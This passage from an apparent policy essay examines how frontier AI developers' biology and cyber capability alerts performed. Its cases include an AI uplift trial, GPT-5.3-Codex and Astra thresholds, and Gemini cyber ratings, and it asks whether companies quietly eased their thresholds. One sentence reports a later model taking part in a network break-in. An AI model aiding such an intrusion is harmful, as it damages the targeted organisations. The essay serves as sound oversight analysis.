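The participants also differed from the people a red line is meant to stop. Most were undergraduates, who had four hours of training in using AI and could not study the tasks outside the sessions. A determined attacker could spend much longer learning. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience most, but the trial excluded them. The participants did, however, have a fully equipped laboratory and were given materials that many attackers would struggle to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

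Newer models may help more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That study used computer-based tasks, so its result may differ from the trial's because of the type of work rather than better models. The trial makes it somewhat more likely that the biology alerts of 2025 were false, but it doesn't settle the question even for the models it tested.

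The study also measured the error in forecasts of how much AI helps people with biology, which studies of test-score forecasts had not done. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Their forecast for the AI group was about 22 points too high, so it erred on the side of caution.

### The cyber alerts

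OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber capability because it passed "canary thresholds" on three tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model at the High level should pass all three, but passing them doesn't prove that a model is at that level. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in another test of multi-stage attacks, which the security company Irregular ran.

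The result for one of the three thresholds may have depended on luck. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On OpenAI's consistency test, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts. Chance could explain a difference that small, so if the threshold was between the two scores, a repeat of the test might have put one of the models on the other side.

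Later events suggest that the alert was not very early. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model that OpenAI also rated High, took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). If that attack meets OpenAI's definition of High, the company's models reached the level within about five months of the alert. The attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same, and an unreleased model also played a key part in it.

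The answer is clearer for Google's alerts. According to Google's statement in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger cyber skills than Gemini 3 Pro, and both models reached the alert threshold, but neither reached the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below the critical level about three months after the first alert.

Both of Google's alerts were false alarms by the strict definition. But well-placed alerts usually are false alarms, and extra testing is far less disruptive than a halt. The main doubt is how Google decides that a model is below the line. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says its cyber risk modelling considers how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks, which is harder to measure than a test score.

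Only Astra's alert ended with a developer finding that the model had crossed the line. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI still described the evidence as preliminary on August 18, but after further tests it announced on September 1 that Astra met the threshold.

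The Astra alert was correct, but it may have come too late. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards while a Critical model is still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's response included pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. If Astra had already crossed the Critical threshold during those activities, the case counts as a miss as well as a confirmed alert. A developer with an adequate buffer would have responded while it could still show that the model was below Critical.

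### Why the alerts are hard to score

Once a developer adds safeguards, nobody can observe what would have happened without them. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have prevented one, the model may have been too weak to help, or nobody may have tried.

Leaving the safeguards off would not solve this problem, because the harm is rare. Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe. It would then have a 99% chance of going a year without contributing to one, compared with 100% for a harmless model. The chance that the dangerous model had contributed to no catastrophe would take about 300 years to fall to 5%.

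A developer can find out whether a model crossed the line by retesting an old copy, even if it can never know how much harm it prevented. But it has little reason to spend money on this once the safeguards are in place and a stronger model has replaced the old one. A participant in the online discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* was confused about how Anthropic distinguishes a model that has reached ASL-3 from one it treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same for users, but the second case is missing data in a record of forecast errors, because no one has established whether the model crossed the line.

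The safeguards can also be hard to check. A critic of OpenAI's system card wrote in *ChatGPT Agent* that a claim to have High-level security controls is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

Three resolved cases are too few to estimate how often alerts are correct. One of the three alerts was confirmed, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 91% for the true rate. That interval assumes the cases are independent, and Google's two probably aren't. The list also omits any models that crossed a red line without an alert. Ho and Berg found no published biology evaluations from four of the eight companies they reviewed in June 2025, so the absence of alerts from those companies is not evidence that their models were safe.

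### Did developers move the thresholds?

Developers changed some tests and thresholds around the time of these alerts. Correcting a threshold because of new evidence about what it measures is honest recalibration, while moving it because models keep reaching it is erosion.

Anthropic dropped one test as soon as it set off an alert. Claude Opus 4 removed near-duplicate lines from a file in 33% of its attempts, above the 20% alert level for autonomy, and Anthropic then declared the test no longer valid for ruling out that level of ability. Although the timing looks suspicious, the decision probably had little effect, because the main consequence of reaching that level was ASL-3 security, which Anthropic was introducing anyway.

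Adding harder tasks to a test can also make an alert level harder to reach, even if no one edits it. OpenAI added four new scenarios to its network-attack test for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2-Codex had passed eight of the 11 older scenarios, or 73%, but it failed all four new ones, so its score fell to 53%. If OpenAI kept the same pass mark, GPT-5.2-Codex would be 20 points further below it. Outsiders can see this effect only because OpenAI tested the older model on the new scenarios and published each result.

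Google's changes are harder to classify. Google DeepMind (2025) announced sharper definitions of its critical levels in September 2025, before it released either Gemini 3 model, so they can't have been a reaction to those two alerts. In April 2026, after both alerts, Google added the lower "tracked" levels, which looks like a tightening. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, objects that Google doesn't explain how the "significant" harm in the tracked level for weapons differs from the "severe" harm in the critical one. A company could move a threshold like this by interpreting the words differently.

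The strongest reason for concern is Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Between April and July 2026, after saying it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic made it harder to reach. The company then reported that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed it. Anthropic's reason for the new wording was sensible, but METR's estimate of the recent speed-up on Anthropic's own index was close to a doubling, so the result could depend on exactly how a doubling is defined.

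### How to tell recalibration from erosion

A company can write its rule for revising thresholds before it knows which model will benefit. The rule shouldn't allow the company to raise an alert level just because several confirmatory tests have come back clean. In the running example, a model forecast at 60 has a 2.3% chance of reaching the red line at 70. Even if the alert level was set correctly, there would be a 79% chance that ten such models in a row would all stay below the line. The company would need about 130 clean results before it had good evidence that the chance of reaching the line was lower than 2.3%. It could learn more from the size of each forecast error.

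The rule should also compare new models with a fixed level rather than with the previous model. Anthropic warns that one of its biology tests can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. If each model can score 3 points more than the last without causing concern, five releases can add 15 points. In assessing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI avoided this mistake by counting the small improvements together.

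Published forecasts make it harder for a company to change its standards after seeing a result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* predicted that models would cross the High cyber threshold in the near future, and the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* repeated it one release later. OpenAI then rated the next Codex model as High. That supports the forecast, but the forecast gave no date or probability, and OpenAI itself decided when it had come true. Outsiders could have scored a forecast such as "a 60% chance by March 2026".

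Outside reviewers can check whether a company has good reasons for changing a threshold, but only if they can see the details. Ho and Berg note that Anthropic hasn't published the marking scheme for its weapons-planning trial, and that companies have an incentive to test or report too little. A full marking scheme could help an attacker, so some secrecy is justified, but a reviewer could examine it in private. Whenever a company changed a threshold, the reviewer could apply the old and new versions to the same model and publish both results. If the model set off the old alert but not the new one, the company would have to show what was wrong with the old threshold before relaxing its safeguards.
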